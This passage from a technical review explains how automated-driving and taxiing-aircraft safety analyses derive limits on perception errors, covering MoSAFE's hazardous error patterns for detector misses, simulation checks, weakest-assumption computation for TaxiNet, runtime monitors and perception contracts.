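The formula reproduces the published 2.29 and 2.76 seconds, and also the 2.39 seconds for an impact at 6 m/s, but it does not match the last row. For 10.3 m/s it gives 3.37 seconds, while the paper prints 3.57. This does not seem to be just a misprint, because the paper uses the printed value to conclude that S3 crashes are impossible with fewer than 36 interrupted steps of a tenth of a second. According to the formula, 35 interrupted steps in a row at the worst moment would cause an impact at 10.8 m/s, which is in S3. The threshold should be 34 steps, so the paper's value is slightly too high, which makes it unsafe.

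Other assumptions in the mapping err towards safety. Injury depends mainly on how much a vehicle's speed changes in the crash, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume this change equals the full impact speed. That is nearly true when a car hits a heavy lorry. When it hits a car of its own weight, the change is about half the impact speed, so an impact at 10.3 m/s would fall into S0 on the same scale. The speed ranges also describe belted people in the front seats of the striking car. They do not apply to people in the vehicle it hits or to pedestrians, and a different kind of obstacle would need a different table.

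*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses a cruder mapping, which links perception failures to serious accidents if they occur when the car should be braking fast and to minor ones if it should be braking slowly. This avoids calculating an impact speed but leaves out how long the failure lasts.

These classes apply only when there is a crash. An interruption of 1.9 seconds at the worst moment does not cause a crash, but the car has to brake almost as hard as it can, and a driver close behind may not manage to stop. The worked example has no vehicle behind, so the interruption counts as harmless there. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure that would capture such a near miss, because it rates missed detections by the peak braking the car then needs to avoid a collision. A companion measure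 rates false detections by the unnecessary braking they cause. In busy traffic, it would be sensible to set a limit on the recovery braking as well as on the crash.

### The resulting pattern

To turn these durations into a pattern, Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the approach into steps of a tenth of a second. The planned approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps. Since 1.97 seconds is a little under 20 steps, they round down and define the hazardous behaviour pattern as follows:

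*Braking is interrupted in at least 19 of the 150 steps.*

If fewer than 19 steps are interrupted, the car does not crash, no matter which steps they are. The patterns for more serious crashes have the same form with higher thresholds: 23 steps for S1 or worse, 28 for S2 or worse, and 36 (or 34, with the correction) for S3. The driving software later tested in a simulator had different parameters and a shorter approach, so its threshold was 24 frames out of 56.

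The pattern contains every sequence of interruptions that could cause a crash, and many that could not. It matches a car that loses 19 separate steps, spread evenly over the approach, and recovers after each one. It also matches a car that loses the first 60 steps in a row, which still stops in time, as the table of starting speeds shows. Even at the worst moment, losing 19 steps interrupts the car for only 1.9 seconds, too short to cause a crash. The S3 pattern also contains sequences that lead to light crashes or none.

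This over-approximation is deliberate, because a single count is much easier to work back from than an exact description of the dangerous sequences, and developers can check it in test data by adding up steps. If the car model is right, the count still rules out every dangerous sequence. However, some acceptable detectors will fail the requirement because their errors occur at harmless moments. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the errors are distributed. For a detector that mostly misses vehicles at long range, where misses are least dangerous, the count could be far too strict.

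### Other forms of pattern

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled braking for a slower vehicle that merges in front, braking for a vehicle ahead that stops hard, unintended acceleration while waiting or following, and failure to yield at a stop sign. They found two more forms useful. One counts only consecutive steps, and the other counts consecutive steps at the beginning of the scenario.

These can be much less strict, but the analyst has to show that they leave out nothing dangerous. In the braking example, a limit of 18 consecutive lost steps would not be enough. The car could lose 18 steps, brake for one and lose another 18, and it would crash if this happened near the end of the approach. A limit on steps lost at the beginning of the approach could be as high as 68, but only if something else guaranteed that braking would not be interrupted again.

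*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a consecutive count for a similar situation with a stopped car ahead. Nine misses in a row make the system lose track of the car, and five more lead to a crash. For its monitoring work, however, the paper treats any single miss within a defined region of the image as hazardous, which is a far larger over-approximation. This may suit a monitor that has to react at once, but as a requirement on a detector it would rule out errors that the rest of the system easily tolerates.

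Insufficient braking needs a different kind of pattern, one that puts an upper bound on how much braking the car loses rather than on the number of steps in which it loses it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider a car that always brakes 14% less than it should. It starts braking late, but the policy makes up for the shortfall by recalculating the required braking as the distance shrinks, and the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. With a 50% reduction throughout the approach, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which is still safe with a 5 m gap. Extending the same equations gives a maximum reduction of about 74%, provided that the brakes can still deliver their full 8 m/s² at the end.

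So this car can still stop in time if it gets only half of its requested braking for the entire approach, but not if it loses all braking for two seconds at the wrong moment. This result depends on a policy that constantly corrects the car's braking. If the car instead chose its braking level once and held it, a 50% reduction would make it stop far too late, and the analyst would have to derive a much tighter bound.

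These patterns describe only speeding up and slowing down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave steering to future work, so two of Graubohm and colleagues' six deviations have no worked pattern yet.

### What the list leaves out

MoSAFE sets aside part of the acceptable crash rate as residual risk to cover pairs of situation and deviation that the analyst overlooked. The crash rates for all the listed situations, plus an allowance for crash-relevant situations missing from the list, must total no more than the acceptable rate for the whole vehicle. A second allowance, within each situation, covers hazardous behaviours that the analyst missed despite using the guide words. In the braking example, if the analyst had thought of interrupted braking but not insufficient braking, crashes from insufficient braking would have to fit within this second allowance.

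It is hard to know how large the allowances should be. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest estimating the first allowance from established catalogues of scenarios. If a catalogue contains kinds of crash missing from the analyst's list, their known frequency gives an idea of how much the list leaves out. This is reasonable for the crashes that human drivers have, but one of the catalogues they cite is a US typology of pre-crash situations from 2007, and a catalogue that old can't show how often an automated car will get into trouble that a human driver would avoid.

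Some hazardous situations are discovered only on the road. In November 2026 Waymo issued two safety recalls for its robotaxis, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's engineers may already have identified both situations, but an analysis built around stationary vehicles would include neither, and a better detector of stationary vehicles would not reduce the risk from them. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios before release and to keep searching while the vehicles are in use. Each scenario they find needs its own pattern and is no longer covered by the residual allowance.

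## Working backward through conventional components

The pattern from the worked example, a loss of braking in at least 19 of 150 steps, describes the car's behaviour, but the detector's developers need a requirement on the detector. Two components lie between the detector and the car's behaviour. The tracker gives the planner the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the planner decides how hard to brake. The analyst works through them in reverse, first finding the tracker errors that would make the planner stop braking in that many steps, and then the detector errors that would cause those tracker errors.

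### Weakest precondition patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model of the approach so far contains only a driving policy and the road. They first add a sensor, a detector, a tracker and an odometry component, which measures the car's own speed. They then check whether the larger model is safe when every component works as intended. It is safe if the detector's range exceeds 117.5 m, the distance at which the approach begins, because the planner then receives the true distance and speed throughout.

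Next they put a switch at each interface. One setting lets the component's real output through. Another replaces it with the correct value, except in steps the analyst chooses, where it inserts an error. For a missed vehicle, the error is the detector's maximum range, which it outputs when it finds nothing. The analyst can therefore give the planner perfect speed readings, make the tracker lose the vehicle in steps 26 to 45, and observe the effect of that error alone.

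The analyst is looking for the weakest precondition pattern. This is the set of all error sequences at a component's input that make its output behave as if someone had injected the hazardous pattern there directly. For the planner, the definition in slightly simplified notation is

wpp_d̃(ℙₐ) = { ρ : A(ρ injected at d̃) ⊆ A(ℙₐ injected at a) }

Here a is the acceleration the planner commands, and d̃ is the distance it receives from the tracker. The symbol ρ stands for one set of faulty steps, such as 26 to 45, and ℙₐ is the hazardous behaviour pattern, which contains every set of at least 19 of the 150 steps. A(…) is the set of acceleration profiles that can result. So a set of tracking failures belongs to the weakest precondition pattern if every acceleration profile it can produce could also result from a hazardous interruption.

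"Weakest" means that the set must be complete. A sequence in which the vehicle is lost in all 150 steps certainly interrupts braking for at least 19 steps, but a limit on that sequence alone would leave out nearly all the others that could cause a crash.

Dijkstra's weakest preconditions describe the starting states that guarantee a correct result, so a programmer who cannot find the exact set can safely use a smaller one. In MoSAFE, they describe inputs that lead to danger, so an analyst who cannot find the exact set has to use a larger one to avoid missing any of those inputs.

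### From the planner to the tracker

When the tracker loses the vehicle, the planner receives the maximum range instead of the true distance. If this range is 150 m and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the formula for the required braking gives 225/290, or about 0.8 m/s². This is below the 1 m/s² at which the planner starts to brake, so the car keeps its speed. At lower speeds the calculated braking is even lower, and the car accelerates. The model of interrupted braking assumed this behaviour.

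When the tracker supplies the true distance, the planner brakes as intended. In the model, only losing the vehicle interrupts braking, and each step in which the tracker loses it causes one step of interrupted braking. The limit on interrupted braking therefore applies unchanged to the tracker, which must not lose the vehicle in 19 or more of the 150 steps.

The match is simple because the modelled planner reacts at once and has no memory. If a real car needed half a second to go from accelerating to full braking, every interruption in braking would last half a second longer than the tracking gap that caused it. A gap of 14 steps could then interrupt braking for 19 steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave such delays out of the worked example, but recommend including them in practice by lengthening each interruption and starting the scenario earlier.

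### From the tracker to the detector

The tracker needs more care because its output depends on earlier frames. In the model, it supplies the true distance until the detector has missed the vehicle in more than a set number of consecutive frames, and then it drops the vehicle. A single new detection restores it. In the driving software that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested, the tracker bridges up to nine consecutive misses. At ten frames a second, one frame corresponds to one step of the model, so a run of 12 misses leaves the planner without the vehicle's distance for only three steps.

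The exact weakest precondition is difficult to specify, according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, so they replace it with an over-approximation. Their argument starts from the fact that this tracker can hide misses but never adds any. If the planner loses the vehicle in 19 steps, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames. They cannot raise this minimum, because a run of misses that begins in the first frame gets no help from the tracker, which has nothing to keep alive yet. There, 19 misses do cause 19 lost steps. The detector may also miss many more frames than the planner loses, so the pattern has no upper bound short of the whole approach. The result is the hazardous error pattern for the detector:

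*The detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames.*

In the notation above, wpp_d̂(ℙₐ) ⊆ ℙ_d̂, where d̂ is the detector's output. The thresholds for more serious crashes carry over in the same way. Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw this last link in their fault tree as a double arrow to show logical implication rather than causation. A dangerous loss of braking implies at least 19 misses, but 19 misses need not cause one.

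Enlarging the set is safe because of a simple inequality. Every dangerous sequence is also in the larger set, so

P(braking interrupted in 19 or more steps) ≤ P(detector misses 19 or more frames)

This covers interruptions caused by missed detections when everything else works as modelled. If tests show that the detector reaches 19 misses in fewer than one approach in a million, dangerous interruptions are at least as rare. But the larger set also contains harmless sequences, which can make a detector fail the requirement. All the sequences below match the pattern for the detector, assuming the nine-frame tracker and the car from the worked example.

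| Detector's misses | Total misses | Steps the planner loses | Can the car crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss in every fifth frame | 30 | 0 | No |
| Three separate runs of nine | 27 | 0 | No |
| One run from the first frame, before the tracker has found the vehicle | 19 | 19 | No |
| One run of 28 | 28 | 19 | No |
| One run of 29 at the worst moment | 29 | 20 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the car brakes perfectly. In the third, it loses nearly two seconds of braking, but at the start of the approach, where it can safely lose almost seven.

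### How much stricter the requirement becomes

The table suggests that an analyst could improve on this limit. For a tracker this simple, a short program can compute the exact number of lost steps by counting every miss in a run that begins with the first frame, and only the misses after the ninth in any later run. The worked example can then tolerate more misses. A run from the first frame is harmless on its own unless it lasts almost seven seconds, and any later run that interrupts braking begins with nine misses that lose no steps. A crash needs at least 20 lost steps, so it needs at least 29 misses. The requirement could therefore limit 29 or more misses instead of 19 or more and still cover every crash that the model predicts.

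The looser limit depends on the tracker's memory. If that memory were only three frames, a run of 23 misses could cause a crash, so the limit of 29 would be unsafe. The limit of 19 would still hold because it does not rely on the tracker. A supplier who builds detectors for several cars might therefore prefer the stricter limit.

How much the over-approximation matters depends on whether misses cluster. Salay and colleagues derived a similar pattern for a car with a laser scanner and a nine-frame tracker. The car's planned braking was 2.01 m/s² and its emergency maximum only 2.86 m/s², so it had little in reserve. Losing braking for 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle, was enough to cause a crash. At ten frames a second, that is five frames, and the nine that the tracker bridges bring the total to 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues point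 out that two separate runs of nine misses reach that total without interrupting the braking.

In ordinary scenes, the detector misses the vehicle ahead in at most an estimated 6.7% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames would be about 1 in 87,000. The most likely dangerous sequence, 14 misses in a row, would have a chance of about 1 in 700 trillion, so almost all the cases that the requirement counted would be harmless.

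But misses are often not independent. Salay and colleagues expect that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. For such a car, most sequences that reach 14 misses will be long unbroken runs, so the simple count is only slightly too strict. It is strictest for detectors whose errors are scattered, which are the safer ones.

If a detector fails the requirement, its developer can run the recorded sequences that reached the limit through the tracker and the model of the car, and count how many would have caused a dangerous loss of braking. If few would have, the analyst should derive a tighter pattern before anyone retrains the network. If many would have, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list three remedies: improve the detector, make the later components less sensitive to its errors, or keep the car out of conditions in which the detector performs badly.

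### What the tracker model leaves out

In the model, the tracker never adds misses, but real trackers may. Many wait for several detections before they accept a new object, so that a single false alarm does not make the car brake. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector misses the vehicle in the first 17 frames and then finds it every time. The planner goes 19 steps without the vehicle, because the tracker does not report it until the third detection. A limit on 19 or more detector misses would not count this sequence, so the pattern would no longer contain every hazardous case.

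Some evidence suggests that such delays matter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined cars following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as newly detected when it reappeared. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The figures apply to that controller and scenario, but a 0.6-second delay would use up six of the 19 steps in the worked example. An analyst should therefore look for any logic that treats a returning object as new, and add its delay to each gap.

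Exactly when the tracker drops an object also matters. If it bridges nine misses and drops the vehicle on the tenth, 14 misses leave the planner without the vehicle for five steps. If it drops the vehicle on the ninth, 13 misses are enough. Written descriptions of trackers can easily be read either way, so the analyst should check the code.

The tracker's memory can also prolong false alarms. A tracker that keeps tracking a real vehicle through nine missed frames may also keep tracking a false detection for nine frames after the detector stops reporting it. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a tracker followed a false detection about 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. An analyst who starts from unintended hard braking therefore cannot assume that the tracker only reduces the detector's errors. A longer memory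 would loosen the limit on misses but could tighten the limit on false alarms.

### Missed detections and speed errors together

To allow for underestimated speed as well as missed detections, the analyst first decides how large a shortfall in braking to tolerate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use 14% as their example.

The next step is to convert that tolerance into a limit on the speed error. The required braking is proportional to the square of the speed, so if the measured speed is too low by a fraction e, the planner requests (1 − e)² of the correct braking. Setting this equal to 1 − η, where η is the tolerated shortfall, gives

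e = 1 − √(1 − η)

For η = 0.14, e is about 7%, or 1.1 m/s at a true speed of 15 m/s.

The three cases (dangerous misses, an excessive speed error, or both) become branches of the fault tree. In each branch, an AND gate joins the condition on the misses to the condition on the speed error, and an OR gate joins the branches. If p is the probability of dangerous misses and q that of an excessive speed error, and the two are independent, the total is

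p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + pq = p + q − pq

When p and q are both small, pq is negligible, leaving the sum p + q. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the errors are independent, which is plausible on a dry road, where wheel sensors and a laser scanner share few causes of error. Snow could affect both by making the wheels slip and hiding the vehicle ahead. The probability of both errors occurring together would then be higher than pq, but the sum would still be a safe upper limit.

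The tolerance for speed error also lowers the limit on misses. Even when the speed error is tolerable, the car may already be braking 14% too gently. It then starts braking later and is closer to the stationary vehicle at any given speed, so a shorter interruption can cause contact. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say the analyst would need to recompute the thresholds but don't give the results. When the equations of the worked example are extended to this case, the shortest interruption that causes contact falls from 1.97 seconds to about 1.56, and the threshold falls from 19 steps to 15.

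A speed error that on its own makes the car overshoot its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm reduces the car's tolerance for missed detections by a fifth. Under a tighter limit, where the odometry never underestimates the speed by more than 2.5%, the braking shortfall stays within 5% and the threshold falls only to 18 steps. The analyst can use these figures to decide whether it is cheaper to improve the speed measurement or the detector.

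The same approach works for more than two inputs. For example, the analyst can add a third source of error, an overestimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, which also weakens the braking. Three inputs give seven combinations in which at least one is beyond its limit, and five give 31. If all the errors are rare and independent, the analyst can ignore combinations of two or more errors and add up the probabilities of the single errors.

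### Testing the prediction on real software

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their model for interrupted braking against WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system, running in a detailed simulator. WISE-ADS has a neural network that detects objects in laser scans and a tracker based on a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. It also has a rule-based planner and conventional speed and steering controllers. Earlier track tests had shown that the simulated braking closely resembled that of the real car, a 2015 Lincoln MKZ.

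They set the model's parameters to match this car, included its reaction time, and predicted 16 safe misses, or seven if the tracker had not yet found the vehicle. To test this, they intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and injected runs of 23 to 27 consecutive misses at the moment the model identified as the worst. They repeated each length 100 times.

Runs of 23 misses caused no collisions in the simulations, runs of 24 caused a collision in 17% of them, and runs of 27 caused one in all of them. The range from 23 to 27 is four frames, or less than half a second if the detector runs at ten frames a second. This narrow range supports the basic form of the requirement, because it suggests that the number of misses largely determines whether the car crashes. The model's limit was seven frames lower, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute mainly to the model's assumption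 of maximum acceleration.

Data from Salay and colleagues allow a rough check of this explanation, because their car had the same tracker memory and an approach of almost the same length. Under their assumption of maximum acceleration (3.02 m/s²), the car could lose braking for only 0.48 seconds. If it held its speed instead, the same equations would give 1.09 seconds, and the smallest dangerous number of misses would rise from 14 to 20. The assumption about acceleration could therefore account for most of the difference.

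All 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. Without the model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima would have had to try random arrangements of misses at random moments, which they estimate would have taken orders of magnitude more simulations. They tested only unbroken runs of misses because, in the model, no other arrangement of the same number of misses does more harm. This seems reasonable for a vehicle that the tracker has already found. Splitting a run in two adds a second reaction delay, but it also lets the tracker bridge another nine frames, so splitting should do more harm only if the delay is longer than those nine frames.

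The final requirement for this car therefore uses the threshold from the simulation and limits the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 consecutive frames. The more cautious model would have given a threshold of 17, and this difference weakens the argument in three ways.

1. No collisions in 100 runs does not mean that collisions are impossible. If 3% of such runs ended in a crash, a series of 100 would still show none about one time in 20. The requirement does not restrict sequences of 23 misses at all, so this possible risk is not covered. About 3,000 runs without a collision would bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, and at 54 seconds each they would take 45 hours.

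2. The simulated car accelerated less than it could have. Choosing 24 relies on it continuing to do so. A new version of the speed controller, or a downhill road, could use up the seven frames of margin without any change to the detector.

3. The comparison applies to a vehicle that the tracker has already found. If a car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle, the tracker has nothing to keep alive. The model's figure for misses without the tracker's help is seven, and the experiment did not test that case. A limit of 24 could be too lax there.

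A cautious developer could set the limit at 17 for vehicles already in view and eight for those that appear late, and accept that some adequate detectors will fail. If that proved too strict, more simulations across gradients, speeds and late appearances would give a better basis for a higher limit than one set of 500 runs.

### Reusing a derived limit

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* takes its figures of nine and five misses from the analysis by Salay and colleagues but uses a different detector, YOLOv5, a network that finds vehicles in camera images. These figures depend on one car's brakes, speed, acceleration and tracker, so they would need checking before anyone used them for another car.

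The paper's upper limit on the crash rate is extremely loose because its calculation counts every miss as a crash. The detector's estimated miss rate is about 23% of frames, even excluding conditions in which it performed badly. If 0.22% of frames involve a stopped vehicle, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.051% of frames, or one crash every three and a quarter minutes at ten frames a second. The paper lets the user set the acceptable rate, but no plausible rate would be that high. The true crash rate must be far lower, but this limit can't be used to estimate how much lower.

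### Where derivation by hand stops working

The braking example is easy to work through because the planner has no memory and responds to a lost vehicle in only one way. A planner that can also change lanes might respond to a missed vehicle by steering towards it, so the analyst could no longer equate a lost vehicle with lost braking. A full Kalman filter is harder to work back through than a counter of missed frames because its output depends on the size and timing of all earlier measurement errors. A tracker that follows many objects may also assign a detection to the wrong object, so an error about one vehicle can become an error about another.

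At the level of the whole car, Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect simple equations of motion and rule-based policies to be enough for a wide range of driving scenarios. They make exceptions for complicated behaviour by other road users and for violent avoidance manoeuvres, in which tyre and suspension physics matter. In these cases, the analyst has to sample cases in simulation and can no longer guarantee that no dangerous case is missing. Inside the software, complex decision logic can make the weakest precondition impossible to derive in practice, or too complicated to use as a requirement.

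Over-approximation helps, but it can accumulate. The analyst may have to enlarge the set at the planner, then enlarge the result again at the tracker. In the worked example, the count already includes interruptions that are too early to matter, and the step through the tracker adds misses that cause no interruption. With several more components in between, the final requirement could be too strict for any detector to meet.

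Czarnecki and Kuwajima derived their patterns by hand and left the necessary tools to future work. A program can compute safe component outputs for finite-state models, but a car's motion is continuous. Engineers could extend the theorem provers they already use to prove programs correct to systems that combine software with physical motion. Such a tool should let the engineer choose between a precise pattern and a simple one. Engineers could also search for crashes in simulation and have a program infer a pattern from the error sequences that caused them, but the pattern may leave out dangerous sequences that the search did not find.

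Engineers would also need tools to extract a small model of one scenario from the full design, and to build the fault tree when several inputs can fail together. Without these tools, a team has to write and maintain a separate model for each scenario, and recheck every model whenever the planner or tracker changes. For a car with frequent software updates, this upkeep may be a bigger obstacle than the original derivation.

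## Computing safe component outputs from a finite-state model

When a system has a finite number of states, a program can do the backward reasoning that MoSAFE leaves to the analyst. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They modelled the aircraft and its controller, left out the camera and the neural network, and computed which network outputs keep the aircraft safe. The result is a weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network under which the rest of the system stays safe.

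A weakest assumption describes the safe output sequences, and a hazardous error pattern describes the dangerous ones. If both were exact, every possible sequence would belong to one or the other. To simplify them safely, an analyst can therefore enlarge a hazardous error pattern but only shrink an assumption.

### The aircraft model

The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to the taxiway's direction. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline to remain on the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the taxiway's direction because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle.

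The coarsest version of the model has three bands of position (left, centre and right) and three of heading (pointing left, straight or right), which gives nine possible estimates. The centre band reaches 2.7 m to either side, and "straight" covers about 11.7 degrees to either side. For each estimate, the controller commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. If the aircraft is in the centre band, pointing straight, and turns right, it moves to the right band and points right. If it then goes straight or turns right again, it breaks a limit.

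Păsăreanu and colleagues first check the model with perfect estimates to look for faults in the controller itself, and find none. They then assume the worst case, in which the network may output any of the nine estimates at any time, wherever the aircraft is.

### The algorithm

Let M be the model of the controller and aircraft, P the safety property and N any combination of camera and network. The weakest assumption A is the condition for which

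N satisfies A if and only if M and N together satisfy P

The "only if" makes A strict enough to guarantee safety, and the "if" keeps A from ruling out any acceptable network. The algorithm computes A in five steps.

1. It combines M with the negation of P, a small model that enters an error state as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit. It then hides the controller's commands, leaving only the estimates and the updates to the aircraft's true state.
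2. It propagates the error state backward. If the system can go from some state to the error state without a new estimate in between, that earlier state also becomes an error state.
3. It makes the model deterministic. Once the commands are hidden, the same visible sequence may lead to several different states, so the algorithm groups these into one. If any state in the group is an error state, the whole group counts as one.
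4. It completes the model by sending every missing transition to an extra state, called a sink. These transitions stand for things that the system never does, so the assumption need not restrict them.
5. It removes the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is in the right band, pointing right, and the network's estimate is "centre, straight". The controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Only hidden steps separate the estimate from the error, so step 2 moves the error back to the estimate, and step 5 removes that estimate from the safe outputs.

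The algorithm modifies one from 2002 for ordinary software components, which propagated errors only over hidden steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues also propagate them over updates to the true state, because the network determines its estimates but cannot stop the aircraft from moving. Suppose a bad estimate sends the aircraft towards the edge, the model updates the aircraft's position, and the error follows. If propagation stopped at the update, the assumption would forbid the update and allow the estimate. A network could then meet the assumption only by preventing the aircraft from having a new position, which is meaningless as a requirement. Propagating the error over the update restricts the estimate instead.

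### Which wrong estimates are tolerable

One can use the published model to work out how many estimates are acceptable in each true state. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and can reach seven of the nine combinations of position and heading.

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
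| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 6 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 of 9 |

A second algorithm turns the assumption into rules for single images. The rule for the last row reads:

*If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the network must output "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right".*

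Two of these estimates are wrong but harmless, because all three make the controller turn left. The size of an error therefore matters less than its effect on the command. If the aircraft is 7.9 m right of the centreline and pointing 30 degrees right, the rule accepts an estimate of 2.6 m left and 12 degrees right, although the position is wrong by 10.5 m. If the aircraft is 2.8 m right and pointing 12 degrees right, the rule rejects an estimate of 2.6 m right and 11 degrees right, which is off by only 0.2 m and 1 degree, because it falls into the bands that make the controller go straight.

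The second case also shows how coarse the grid is. A real aircraft 2.8 m from the centreline would have time to correct its course, but the model treats all positions in the right band as the same.

The rules are still much easier to meet than a requirement for correct estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure how often TaxiNet confuses the bands. Their model treats position and heading errors as independent. Under that assumption, their figures imply that when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, the network estimates both bands correctly about 31% of the time and satisfies the rule about 74% of the time.

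### How far it scales

Păsăreanu and colleagues refined the position grid in stages, keeping three bands of heading, and ran the algorithm on a laptop.

| Position bands | Possible estimates | States in the aircraft and controller model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

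The assumption stays small, but the time rises steeply between the last two rows, growing 28-fold while the model grows about fourfold. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger system could have too many states to handle, and suggest grouping estimates that lead to the same decision.

The braking example would already be near this size. With distance in steps of half a metre, speed in steps of half a metre per second and a tracker that counts missed frames, there are about 78,000 combinations of distance, speed and count. Even that grid is too coarse, because at 2.54 m/s, the speed at which losing braking is most dangerous, the car covers only a quarter of a metre in a tenth of a second. A model that rounded to the nearest half metre could therefore show the car as not moving. A finer grid would still be worth having because the algorithm tracks when each miss occurs. It could accept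 a detector that misses the vehicle for the first 60 frames and then finds it, which MoSAFE's simple count rejects.

### Testing against the assumption

Proving the whole system safe requires showing that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model every condition the camera will operate in. They propose using the assumption in two other ways.

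Developers can use the assumption as a test specification by running the network on a sequence of simulator images and checking whether the assumption allows the resulting sequence of outputs. Testing against the single-image rules is easier because it requires only separate images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. A network that met every rule on every image would also satisfy the full assumption. The industrial partner already uses the rules to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training networks to meet the rules rather than match the exact position, but have not tried it.

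Such tests can find violations but cannot show that there are none. Developers therefore still need statistical testing to estimate how often the network breaks the rules.

### Monitoring the network in operation

The other use is as a run-time monitor, a program that follows the network's outputs and stops the system before it acts on a forbidden one. This can guarantee safety however bad the network is, if the model is right and stopping is safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for the pilot, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not be able to stop safely.

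In operation, the monitor normally cannot access the true position, which is why the system needs the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. They prove that removing information in this way can only make an assumption stricter or leave it unchanged.

In the taxiing model, for example, suppose the aircraft is pointing straight but could be in either the left or the right band. If the monitor had the true position, it could accept six estimates in either band. Without it, the monitor has to reject any estimate that would be dangerous in either band, which leaves only the three that make the controller go straight. If the aircraft might be in the left band pointing left or in the right band pointing right, no estimate is safe in both cases, so the monitor has to stop the aircraft.

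This problem does not arise in the published example, because the aircraft always starts in the same state and responds to each command in only one way. The monitor can therefore compute the true state from the commands that the estimates have triggered. As a result, the assumption in the scaling table has one state for each true state the aircraft can reach, which is always two fewer than the number of possible estimates.

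In the model, an aircraft in the centre band that is pointing "straight" and keeps going straight stays in the band forever. A real aircraft in that state could be 2.6 m right of the centreline and pointing 11 degrees right. If it kept that heading, it would leave the taxiway after about 28 m, and the monitor would accept "centre, straight" all the way to the edge. A guarantee for the real aircraft needs a model that allows for such drift, and the monitor would then have to be stricter.

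Over a long enough journey, the monitor will almost certainly stop the aircraft. If each estimate has at least a probability p of being forbidden, the chance of completing n estimates without a stop is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability of a violation for two versions of TaxiNet. It tended towards 1 for both, but rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. Their published error frequencies for the three-band model give a violation probability of about 8% after two estimates, 49% after ten and 97% after fifty.

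These stops are justified in this model because every forbidden estimate would take the aircraft past a limit on its next move. The figures therefore reflect the network's errors and the coarse grid. Pasareanu writes in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the monitor is safe but prevents the system from operating.

Filtering out doubtful images first can reduce the number of stops. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested a check designed to detect, from TaxiNet's internal activity, images the network is likely to misjudge. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops only after several failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network placed the heading in the correct band for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. The check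 also reduced the calculated probability that the aircraft would break a limit.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract also limits a network's errors to what the rest of the system can tolerate, but only for one moment at a time. For each true state, it gives a set of outputs the network may produce. The idea comes from *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021).

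It relies on an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For a car that keeps to its lane, this might be a range of positions and headings from which the controller can always steer back. If R is the invariant and M(x) is the set of outputs allowed in state x, the contract has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: from any state x in R, every output in M(x) leads to a next state that is also in R.
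- Conformance: in any state x in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the network's actual output is in M(x).

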